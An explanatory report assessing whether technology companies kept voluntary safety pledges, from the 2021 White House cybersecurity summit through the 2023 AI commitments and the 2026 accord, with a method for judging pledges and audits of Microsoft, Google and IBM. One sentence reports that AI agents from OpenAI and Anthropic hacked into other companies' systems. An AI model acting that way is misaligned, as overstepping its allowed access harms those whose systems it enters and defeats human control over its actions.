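# Have technology companies kept their voluntary safety and security pledges? The record from the 2021 White House cybersecurity summit to the AI commitments of 2023 and after

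## The pledges and how the White House came to seek them

Under two presidents, the White House has gathered technology executives and announced voluntary pledges by their companies. The August 2021 pledges covered cybersecurity. The 2023 pledges covered artificial intelligence (AI), as did a shorter set that six companies signed in September 2026.

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company that no law requires and that carries no set penalty if broken. A company that has publicly agreed to a set of such commitments is a signatory. Breaking a pledge can still carry some legal risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and that a company could get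 into trouble with the agency by failing to do what it had publicly promised.

Governments seek voluntary pledges because mandates are slow to impose and sometimes beyond their legal power. A new legal duty usually needs an act of Congress or an agency that already has authority over the industry. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021), held on the eve of that year's meeting, an official described a "spectrum of asking to mandating". The administration had used its leverage to impose mandates on pipelines and on firms that sell software to the federal government. Elsewhere it asked, partly to give companies advance notice, according to the official. Voluntary security goals for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and fuel, showed owners what the government thought reasonable and let them start before the same standards applied to everyone.

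A pledge appeals to companies because it may delay a law they would like less and lets them choose how to meet it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts that freedom as an advantage, since companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and aim for more than minimizing their legal exposure. It adds that governments with different legal systems can ask for the same commitments. But the paper also notes that a company can sign and change nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders can't verify, and that usually nobody is responsible for monitoring it. Even a willing company may struggle to keep a promise that depends on suppliers and competitors acting too.

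### The cybersecurity summit of August 2021

Joe Biden became president in January 2021, weeks after the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion. Attackers, widely believed to be working for Russia, had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, which gave them a way into the government agencies and businesses that installed the updates. Ransomware attacks followed, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Two of them briefly disabled a major US pipeline and a big meat distributor, according to Axios' *The government-industry cyberdefense dance*. Tucker (2021), in *Biden to meet with private sector in August on cybersecurity issues*, reported that by July the White House was scrambling to help companies fend off criminal groups based in Russia.

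The meeting took place on 25 August 2021 (hereafter the 2021 summit). The White House invited Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, IBM and the payroll company ADP from the technology industry. Banks, insurers, and schools and charities that teach computing skills also attended, and energy and water companies joined some sessions. Fox Business' *Biden calls on private tech sector to help 'raise the bar'* (2021) reported that several chief executives attended in person, including Tim Cook of Apple, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Facebook, which had recently clashed with the administration over COVID-19 misinformation, did not take part. Axios thought the timing was awkward for the other technology companies as well, because the government was also pursuing antitrust lawsuits and investigations against the industry.

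In a public request that took about three minutes, Biden told his guests that private companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure and that the government could not meet the cybersecurity threat alone (*Remarks by President Biden on Collectively Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2021). He said they had the power, the capacity and the responsibility to "raise the bar on cybersecurity". He also said that roughly half a million cybersecurity jobs were unfilled.

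Officials had been more specific in private, discussing possible initiatives with the participants for some weeks before the summit. Judging by the White House briefing, they wanted technology companies to build security into their products from the start, because otherwise the burden falls on small firms and on people who are less at ease with computers. The official compared this to cars, which nobody buys without an airbag and then adds one separately. They also wanted operators of critical infrastructure to be able to see what is happening on their industrial networks, and hoped that insurers could push their customers towards better security habits.

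Several participants then announced pledges, each in its own terms, with no common text to sign. The White House's *Biden Administration and Private Sector Leaders Announce Ambitious Initiatives* (2021) lists pledges ranging from multi-billion-dollar spending plans to free training.

### The AI commitments of 2023

The next round of pledges did have a common text. The release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 had set off a surge of investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that in April 2023 Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cybersecurity adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies to discuss the security risks of these tools, and urged them to consider marking AI-made content. In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris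 convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies asked for a further meeting on cyber threats. The administration also consulted twenty foreign governments.

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the 16th and last signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

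They all agreed to eight promises, the 2023 commitments, which the White House grouped under safety, security and trust. In plain words, the safety promises are these:

1. Red-team AI systems, with the company's own staff and with outsiders, for misuse, harm to society and dangers to national security.
2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

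Under security:

3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.

And under trust:

5. Develop ways for users to tell whether sound or images came from an AI system, such as watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what the systems can and cannot do, and on what people should and should not use them for.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
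8. Build and deploy advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Biden's later executive order on AI, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines it more formally as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The third promise singles them out for this reason. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that, for the same reason, senior US officials had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal them.

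A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, but the commitments set a higher bar. Where they mention particular models, the July text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* restricts them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Five of the eight promises carry this limit in their detailed wording: those on red-teaming, weights, rewards for finding flaws, marking of content and public reports. On the day the seven companies signed, no released model fell under those five. The clause is also unclear about time. If "current" means July 2023, every later model more powerful than GPT-4 is covered. If the frontier moves with each release, a company could publish a strong model that was less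 powerful than a rival's, and the five promises would not apply to it.

The September text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This matters most for companies behind the leaders. Under the July wording, a new model from Cohere or Salesforce that trailed GPT-4 would have been out of scope, but under the September wording it counts if it is the company's best so far. The September version is looser elsewhere, adding that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, and that red-teaming should cover the listed dangers "where relevant" to a model's capabilities and use.

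In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", with no fixed end date. The July document calls the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations, and the September announcement calls them a bridge to government action. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was already planning a bill. However, Ee and O’Brien, writing for the research organisation GovAI, left open whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation.

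The commitments also leave a lot out. Ee and O'Brien observed that companies had to red-team their models but did not have to say how the results would affect a decision to release one, and that the promise to mark AI content did not cover text. The commitments do not settle when a company should let the public download a model's weights, on which Meta and most of the other companies disagreed. *Biden announces AI safeguards after meeting with tech leaders* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) reported that they also left out jobs, competition, copyright and the environmental impact of building models, and that they called for outside oversight without naming who would do it.

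### The executive order and the later pledges

The commitments were meant to lead to government action, which came quickly but in a form that a later president could cancel. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which built on the commitments and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. The White House reported that by July 2024 agencies had completed every task due within 270 days, including draft guidelines on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. Congress had not passed a general AI law to back the commitments or the order.

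Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of others listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A further order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked one. Wang and colleagues note that the repeal did not undo the companies' 2023 commitments, which makes sense because the order had not imposed them.

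By then other governments were also seeking voluntary pledges. The G7 and Canada had each written a voluntary code for AI developers, and in May 2024 AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (the Seoul commitments). These centre on safety frameworks, documents in which a company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and says what it will do if it finds them.

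The newest pledge came from President Trump, who had cancelled his predecessor's order and preferred to let the industry police itself. CIO Dive, covering Trump's June 2026 executive order on the review of AI models, quoted the argument that America leads through "voluntary frameworks rather than regulation". On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the 2026 accord), which relies on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Associated Press report in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's Nadella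 and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

| Date | Who asked | Who pledged | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2021 | White House (Biden) | Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft; also insurers and education bodies | Cybersecurity |
| 21 July 2023 | White House (Biden) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | AI safety, security and trust |
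| 12 September 2023 | White House (Biden) | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | The same eight commitments, with a changed scope |
| May 2024 | Hosts of the Seoul summit (South Korea and the United Kingdom) | AI companies from several countries | Safety frameworks for frontier models |
| 26 July 2024 | White House (Biden) | Apple | The 2023 commitments |
| 29 September 2026 | White House (Trump) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Controls and audits for frontier models |

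Four companies pledged in both 2021 and 2023: Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Apple, the other large technology company with a pledge from the 2021 summit, joined the AI commitments a year after the first signatories. Google is the only company that pledged in 2021, 2023 and 2026. For these companies, at least, the cybersecurity promises were nearly two years old when the AI commitments appeared, so there was already a record to check.

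In *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023), an Associated Press report that Fortune published on the day of the July announcement, James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media said that history gave little reason to trust technology companies' voluntary pledges.

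## How to judge whether a voluntary pledge was kept

Testing Steyer's claim requires a rule for deciding when a company has kept a pledge, and the choice of rule can greatly change the answer. Suppose a software firm pledges to train 100,000 people in cybersecurity within three years, and at the end reports 120,000 enrolments. Only 60,000 people finished a course, and 40,000 of them took courses the firm already offered before the pledge. If enrolments count, the firm delivered 120% of its pledge. If only people who finished a course count, it delivered 60%, and if the course must also be new, it delivered 20%.

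The firm's press office will prefer the first figure, and its critics will prefer the last. Following seven steps in order settles most of these choices before anyone looks at the result.

### Fixing the text and the evidence

The first step is to establish the pledge's exact text, date and scope. A pledge often exists in several versions. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* (2023) points out that in July 2023 the White House issued a press release with a link to a more specific list of commitments, and that some of the companies posted their own accounts of what they had agreed to. It is sensible to use the most detailed version that the company itself endorsed. Scope alone can determine whether a pledge was kept, since five of the 2023 commitments did not apply to any model already on the market. The date shows when the pledge took effect,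 and so which activities were new.

Step 2 is to split the pledge into indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about what the company did that somebody can check. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the 2023 promise to protect unreleased model weights included limiting access to people whose job requires it and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. Whether a company has done each of these is a better indicator than whether it has "invested in cybersecurity", which nearly every company has. Wang and colleagues later turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators.

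Some wording is hard to test this way. Kelley Drye found "wiggle room" in verbs such as "developing" and "prioritizing". *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) criticised the lack of target dates, interim reports and independent audits. Without a target date, a company that has done nothing has not missed a deadline. In the invented example, "train" could mean enrolling people or seeing them through to the end. Enrolments are also a weak measure because one person who signs up for three courses counts three times.

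Step 3 is to choose the evidence. No source is complete, and each tends to miss something different.

| Evidence | Main strength | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Figures and dates that nobody else has | Failures, and the definitions behind the figures |
| Outside audits | Access to private records | Anything outside the scope that the company agreed with the auditor |
| Journalism | Conduct that the company would rather hide | Promises that the company quietly kept, which are rarely news |
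| Official inquiries | Legal power to demand documents and testimony | Most companies, because inquiries tend to follow a disaster or a complaint |

Official inquiries can also be confidential. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel a company to hand over documents and answer written questions, but its investigations are generally non-public until it files a complaint (FTC, 2025).

Step 4 is to decide how to treat silence. Counting every unanswered question as a failure penalizes companies that have good reasons to keep quiet. Few security teams, for example, would publish how they guard model weights. But leaving unanswered questions out would let a company raise its score by publishing less. It seems best to judge silence by what the company promised. If it promised to publish a report and no report exists, it has broken the promise. If it promised to do something in private, silence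 doesn't show whether it kept the promise. For example, if the invented firm had published only its enrolments, nobody outside could have known how many people it had trained.

### Would the company have done it anyway?

Step 5 is to estimate what the company would have done without the pledge. Nobody can observe this directly, so evaluators usually look at the company's record before the pledge and at how similar companies that made no pledge behaved.

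In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than a hundred management practices. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the codes required effort but let firms decide what results to aim for. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves once a year, and the chief executive signed the findings. By the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

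King and Lenox had unusually good evidence because, since 1987, the Environmental Protection Agency has collected yearly reports from factories on their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not the owner has made any pledge. They used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 did in 1996.

They first weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then, for each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. This kept plants from scoring badly just because they were large or in a dirty branch. Finally, they tested whether members' scores improved faster than non-members'.

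Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 of a standard deviation a year in the comparison of firms and 0.021 in the comparison of plants. The gap is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That method can estimate the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about any claim that the programme did harm, and were more confident that it had not helped its members.

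The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the average yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. A member could still have cited its own share of the fall as proof that the programme worked, and a judge who looked only at members would probably have agreed.

The study has weaknesses, several of which King and Lenox raised. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, so the two groups differed from the start. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse in 1990. The statistical models explained little of the variation in improvement. The programme may have changed non-members too, so they may not show what members would have done without it. King and Lenox suggested that the programme had turned the attention of campaigners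 and the public towards firms outside it.

Later researchers tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, corrected for this in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) group that study with King and Lenox's work as evidence that such programmes can be counter-productive, but add that other economists argue "with equal conviction" that voluntary pollution programmes work well.

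Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and found that taking part in Responsible Care reduced accidents. To separate the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joins, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which affected a firm's decision to join but not the accidents at a given plant. The programme therefore seems to have failed on pollution but succeeded on safety, a difference that a single verdict would have hidden.

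The method is hard to apply to AI. Almost all the leading American developers signed the 2023 commitments, so there are few comparable firms that didn't sign, and there is no public record of each developer's safety practices like the pollution reports for factories. For most technology pledges, step 5 has to rely on the company's own earlier plans and products.

In the training example, the 20% figure is a rough estimate of the share of people who would not have been trained without the pledge. It assumes that all 40,000 people on the older courses would have finished them anyway. The figure is too low if the firm used the pledge to advertise those courses, and too high if the new courses mostly drew people away from the old ones.

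A company that promises what it was already planning to do, and does it, has kept its pledge, unless the text promised something additional. The earlier plans weaken the claim that the pledge made a difference, but whether it made a difference is better recorded separately.

### Side effects, changed texts and verdicts

Step 6 is to look for effects that nobody promised. If the invented firm's courses teach only its own products, the pledge may also produce customers who stay because switching to another supplier would cost too much, which economists call lock-in. King and Lenox described another side effect as a "smoke screen". When good and poor performers sign the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and after an accident a poor performer can point to its membership as a sign that it took care. Side effects can also be good, as the faster progress of the non-members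 may have been.

Step 7 is to compare the pledge's current wording with a copy saved when it was made, because companies can edit their websites without notice. The date of any change matters, as does whether the company announced it. A revision can also strengthen a pledge. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to an industry statement in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every participant in Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, needed independent certification (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

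After the seven steps, each part of a pledge gets one of five verdicts:

- Kept: the company did what the text required, by the deadline if there was one. Where the only evidence is the company's own word, the verdict should come with that warning.
- Partly kept: the company did some of what it promised, or did all of it late.
- Broken: the company failed to do what it promised, or did the opposite, while the promise still stood.
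- Rewritten or withdrawn: the company changed the promise or dropped it. Its conduct before the change still falls under the old text.
- Cannot be told: the evidence does not settle the matter, or the wording is so loose that no conduct could have broken it.

The invented firm promised to train people, which ordinarily means something closer to having them finish a course than having them sign up for one. It reached 60% of its target, so it partly kept the pledge. If it had promised only to "offer training to" 100,000 people, it would probably have kept the pledge.

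### What can follow from a breach

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) sets out three conditions that a broken pledge must meet for the agency to treat it as deceptive. The pledge must involve a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, it must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. It does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived.

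Where a company made its promise matters little. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency's warning that firms selling access to AI models must honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". Kelley Drye argues that the agency can also enforce the 2023 commitments, which executives affirmed publicly at the White House. The main precedent it cites is a long run of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States.

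A promise is specific enough when some fact could show it to be false. Kelley Drye picks out two of the 2023 commitments, on red-teaming and public reports. A company that claimed to red-team its models but released a covered one without any testing would have made a false statement. The FTC brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a tool for spotting AI-written text. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), Workado said it had developed the tool on a broad range of material, but the FTC alleged that the model was trained mainly to classify academic writing.

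Vague pledges are hard to enforce because they contain nothing to disprove. One funded project may be enough to make "we are prioritizing research on bias" true. The FTC also generally does not act against obvious exaggeration or honestly held opinions. The 2023 signatories wrote that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulation arrives, so a company that drops one early can say that it intended to keep it when it signed. It is also harder to argue that promises made mainly to the government, such as sharing information about risks, influenced what consumers bought.

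The law firm Kelley Drye thinks loose wording protects companies less than it seems. The FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary person, and has used this approach against hundreds of obscure privacy policies. But most of those cases ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to test it. The International Center for Law & Economics is more doubtful about AI. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about companies that secretly steer their AI systems away from accurate answers. In its comments on the proposal, the center examined what the main AI providers tell the public and concluded that the agency may have no viable case.

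Even a clear breach seldom brings an immediate fine. The FTC usually files a complaint, and the company can accept an order without admitting liability. Civil penalties come mainly when a company violates a final order or a formal FTC rule, as when Facebook paid for breaking an earlier order. A settlement for a first offence can include a payment, but it is often small. DiResta reports that a media company agreed to pay $880,000 over an advertising service that it falsely claimed could listen to people's conversations. States have almost identical laws.

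Whether the FTC uses its power also depends on who runs it. In December 2025, following President Trump's order on AI, the FTC cancelled a settlement reached under the previous administration with Rytr, a maker of AI writing tools. DiResta describes the current policy as narrower but says the FTC still pursues concrete false claims about products. None of the AI cases in DiResta's account concerns a White House pledge.

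The FTC may be about to test these limits on the largest developers. On 30 September 2026, the day after companies signed the 2026 accord, it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others since the summer (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reported that the investigation covers deceptive as well as unfair practices. In October the agency demanded marketing material and records of security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A deception case needs both kinds of document because it compares what a company did with what it told people.

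On 14 October, eight states each sued OpenAI in their own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports the allegation that OpenAI misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing. A public claim about a product's safety testing is easier to prove false than most of what the companies promised the White House.

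## What the cybersecurity pledges of 2021 and 2024 delivered

Every deadline from the 2021 summit has now passed. The three-year terms ended in August 2024 and the five-year terms in August 2026. Most of the headlines were about the money. *Microsoft, Google Among Tech Giants Pledging Big Money to Cybersecurity* (Burt, 2021) put the total at more than $30 billion, nearly all from Microsoft and Google. Nobody outside those two companies can check whether they spent it. There is better evidence on whether the companies kept their cheaper promises, to train people and to give things away.

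The verdicts below rest on the wording of the White House fact sheet and on the companies' own announcements.

| Company | Pledge | Deadline | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Invest $20 billion in security | August 2026 | An executive's later mention of the sum | Cannot be told |
| Google | Invest $10 billion in security | August 2026 | No accounting has come to light | Cannot be told |
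| Google | Help 100,000 Americans earn digital skills certificates | August 2024 | Google's count of 350,000 US graduates | Kept, on Google's word |
| IBM | Train 150,000 people in cybersecurity | August 2024 | IBM's count of 119,500 a year before the deadline | Partly kept at least, probably kept |
| IBM | Set up security centres with more than 20 historically Black colleges | None | IBM's report for 2023 | Kept, on IBM's word |
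| Amazon | Open its staff security training to the public | October 2021 | The course itself | Kept |
| Amazon | Give cloud customers free login devices | None | The terms of the offer | Kept in Amazon's version, partly kept in the White House's |
| Apple | Start a security programme for its suppliers | None | Wording with no target to test | Cannot be told |

### Microsoft's $20 billion

The White House announced that Microsoft would invest $20 billion over five years to speed up its work on "cyber security by design", which means building protection into products from the start, and to deliver advanced security products. Thurrott's *Microsoft CEO Meets with Biden, Agrees to Quadruple Cybersecurity Spending* noted that the company had published no formal blog post about the investment, and quoted a tweet in which CEO Satya Nadella gave the same sum and period. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Pledges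 $20B Cybersecurity Investment After White House Talk* called Nadella's posts low-key and contrasted them with the publicity Microsoft gave a $5 billion investment in internet-connected devices in 2018. The fullest version of the pledge that Microsoft endorsed is about a sentence long. Nadella did not state the company's earlier spending, define what would count as investment in security, or promise a report at the end.

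Reporters supplied the missing baseline, but their accounts differed on how much of Microsoft's pledge was new money. GeekWire, citing Reuters, reported that Microsoft would quadruple its security spending to $20 billion over five years. That implies previous spending of $1 billion a year and $15 billion in new money. Axios wrote that Microsoft would spend an "additional" $20 billion, which would bring the five-year total to $25 billion if the earlier pace was the same $1 billion a year.

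The company's own wording favours the lower total. Neither the White House nor Nadella used the word "additional", and a company that promises to invest $20 billion has kept its word if it invests $20 billion. How much of that was new is another matter, because $1 billion a year is a doubtful starting point. It resembles a figure from 2017, when a Microsoft executive told Reuters that the company would continue to invest over $1 billion a year in security research and development, acquisitions excluded, according to Fortune's *Microsoft Will Pour More than $1 Billion Annually Into Cybersecurity* (2017). For the quadrupling to be right, Microsoft must have been spending about as much in 2021 as it had four years earlier. By then its security products were bringing in more than $10 billion a year, as GeekWire noted, so flat spending seems unlikely. Every extra $1 billion in the true old pace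 takes $5 billion off the increase:

| Assumed old pace, per year | Old pace over five years | Total under the pledge | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion ("quadruple") | $5 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| $1 billion ("additional $20 billion") | $5 billion | $25 billion | $20 billion |
| $2 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| $4 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | None |

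In the last row, Microsoft could have kept its pledge by changing nothing.

Microsoft's accounts do not help to choose between the rows. The company's last five financial years, which ended in June 2026, match the pledge's term almost exactly. But the income statement in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US securities law requires, has a single line for research and development, which was $29.5 billion in the 2024 financial year, $32.5 billion in 2025 and $35.6 billion in 2026. That line covers security together with cloud computing, AI, devices and operating systems. Security is also not one of the three business segments in which Microsoft reports its results, and its security products fall under more than one of them.

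A $20 billion pledge requires $4 billion a year, and a $25 billion pledge requires $5 billion. The two readings differ by $1 billion a year, about 3% of the 2025 research budget, which was already growing by roughly $3 billion a year. Some security spending may also fall outside the research budget, for example in the cost of running data centres. An outsider with the full set of filings could not tell whether security spending had totalled $12 billion, $20 billion or $25 billion.

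There are a few hints that Microsoft spent what it pledged. It reported in *A Commitment to a Safer Future for the Philippines* (2024) that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on a security programme begun in November 2023. Assuming each engineer cost $200,000 a year, a full year of that work would cost $6.8 billion, well above the $4 billion a year that the pledge implied. But Microsoft started the programme after intruders had broken into its own systems, which gave it ample reason to spend the money regardless of its pledge to Biden.

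*Microsoft invests $20 billion to combat growing cyberthreats*, an article on the trade site The Mainstream, paraphrases Vasu Jakkal, who runs Microsoft's security marketing and strategy, as expecting a significant portion of the company's "$20 billion five-year R&D investment" to go to its operations in India. The article's date is uncertain, but Jakkal cited figures for 2024, so Microsoft was probably still counting spending towards its 2021 pledge three years later. Spending in India does not breach the pledge, which set no limit on where the money should go, though American readers of the White House announcement might not have expected it.

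Microsoft also had a strong commercial reason to spend. Its security business was taking in more than $20 billion a year by August 2025, according to *Microsoft at Deutsche Bank’s 2025 Technology Conference* (2025), about double the 2021 figure. One year's sales now exceed the whole five-year pledge. Rob Enderle, an analyst whom Burt interviewed two days after the summit, saw nothing in the companies' promises that they weren't already working on, since they compete on security. Chris Gonsalves of the research firm Channelnomics wondered what Microsoft had been doing until then if it was only now committing to secure products, but he thought that sums in the tens of billions showed real commitment.

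MeriTalk, which covers government technology, pointed out in 2021 that the announcement did not make clear how much of Microsoft's $20 billion in spending was new. That is still unclear. The five-year term ended on 25 August 2026, and neither Microsoft, the government nor the press appears to have published an accounting of the money.

### Google's $10 billion and its certificates

Google's announcement was longer than Microsoft's, but its spending pledge has the same defects. Google promised $10 billion over five years to strengthen cybersecurity, "including" zero trust, the software supply chain and open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Zero trust is an approach in which no person, device or network gets access merely because it is already inside the system, and the software supply chain is the outside code and tools that go into a program. Because of the word "including",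 spending on anything else that improves security would count too.

Google also described itself in the same post as a pioneer of zero trust and as having put security at the centre of its products for two decades. Much of the $10 billion may therefore have paid for work that was already in its budget. In 2022 Google bought Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, for $5.4 billion, which would cover more than half of the pledge if acquisitions counted. Google did not specify whether they did, and no later accounting of the $10 billion has come to light, so the verdict is the same as for Microsoft.

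In the same post, Google said it would give $100 million to independent foundations that manage open-source security, such as the Open Source Security Foundation. The foundations could confirm what they received, so this pledge would have been much easier to check than the $10 billion one, which had no outside recipients.

Google's training pledge was to help 100,000 Americans earn its Career Certificates within three years. The certificates are awarded for completing online courses that take three to six months of part-time study. When Google launched a fund to support the programme in 2022 (Johnson, 2024, *Two years of progress for the Google Career Certificates Fund*), over 70,000 people had already graduated from it in the United States, according to Social Finance's *Google Launches Fund with Goal to Drive $1B in Aggregate Wage Gains*. Google has since reported 350,000 US graduates.

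About 280,000 of the 350,000 graduates finished after the fund's launch, nearly three times the number Google pledged. This somewhat understates what Google achieved after its promise, because it leaves out anyone who finished between the summit and the launch. But 350,000 is a running total, and it doesn't show how many people had finished by August 2024. Google would have missed its deadline only if fewer than 100,000 of the 280,000 had finished in the first two and a half years or so, which is possible but unlikely.

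It is more doubtful whether this helped with cybersecurity. Biden had told the summit about half a million unfilled cybersecurity jobs. Google offered certificates "in fields like IT Support and Data Analytics", which teach data privacy and security among other skills. One graduate featured in its own report took a course in user interface design, and that counts towards the pledge too. Google's announcement openly named the fields, and the White House described the certificates as covering digital skills. Google kept the pledge, but it was a promise of general job training.

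The programme was already growing before the summit, and 70,000 Americans had finished it by the following year. Without a figure for August 2021, it is hard to estimate how many of the later graduates would have finished it anyway.

### IBM's 150,000 trainees

IBM pledged to train 150,000 people in cybersecurity over three years and to set up Cybersecurity Leadership Centers with more than 20 historically Black colleges and universities.

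IBM announced partnerships for cybersecurity leadership centres at six historically Black colleges and universities in May 2022 and had 20 by that September, according to Campus Technology's *IBM to Co-Create Cybersecurity Leadership Centers at 20 HBCUs* (2022). Staff and students at each college were to get free coursework, certifications, software and practical exercises. IBM's *2023 ESG Report* puts the number of colleges at over 20. This meets the wording of the pledge, but a partnership that offers free course materials is a modest thing to call a centre, and the number of colleges does not show how many students used the materials.

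The last public figure, from August 2023, puts IBM ahead of schedule on its training pledge but doesn't cover the final year. Almost two years into the three-year pledge, IBM had given cybersecurity training to more than 119,500 learners, according to its *Preparing Our Country for a Cyber Future* (2023), which reproduces the company's entry in a White House list of workforce commitments. That is 80% of the target of 150,000 in two-thirds of the time. At the same rate, about 5,000 people a month, IBM would have reached the target around February 2024, six months early.

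Two details weaken the case a little. The same entry gave IBM's deadline as the end of 2024, although three years from the summit would have ended in August. IBM may have rounded to the calendar year, and at its pace the extra four months should not have mattered. IBM also seems not to have published a final count. Its 2023 ESG report, published the following year, has a long table of progress against goals, including teaching skills to 30 million people by 2030 and planting 50 pollinator gardens, but the table omits the 150,000 target. IBM described the table as a subset of its goals, so the result can't be inferred from the omission. It is still odd for a company to stop reporting on a target that it was about to beat.

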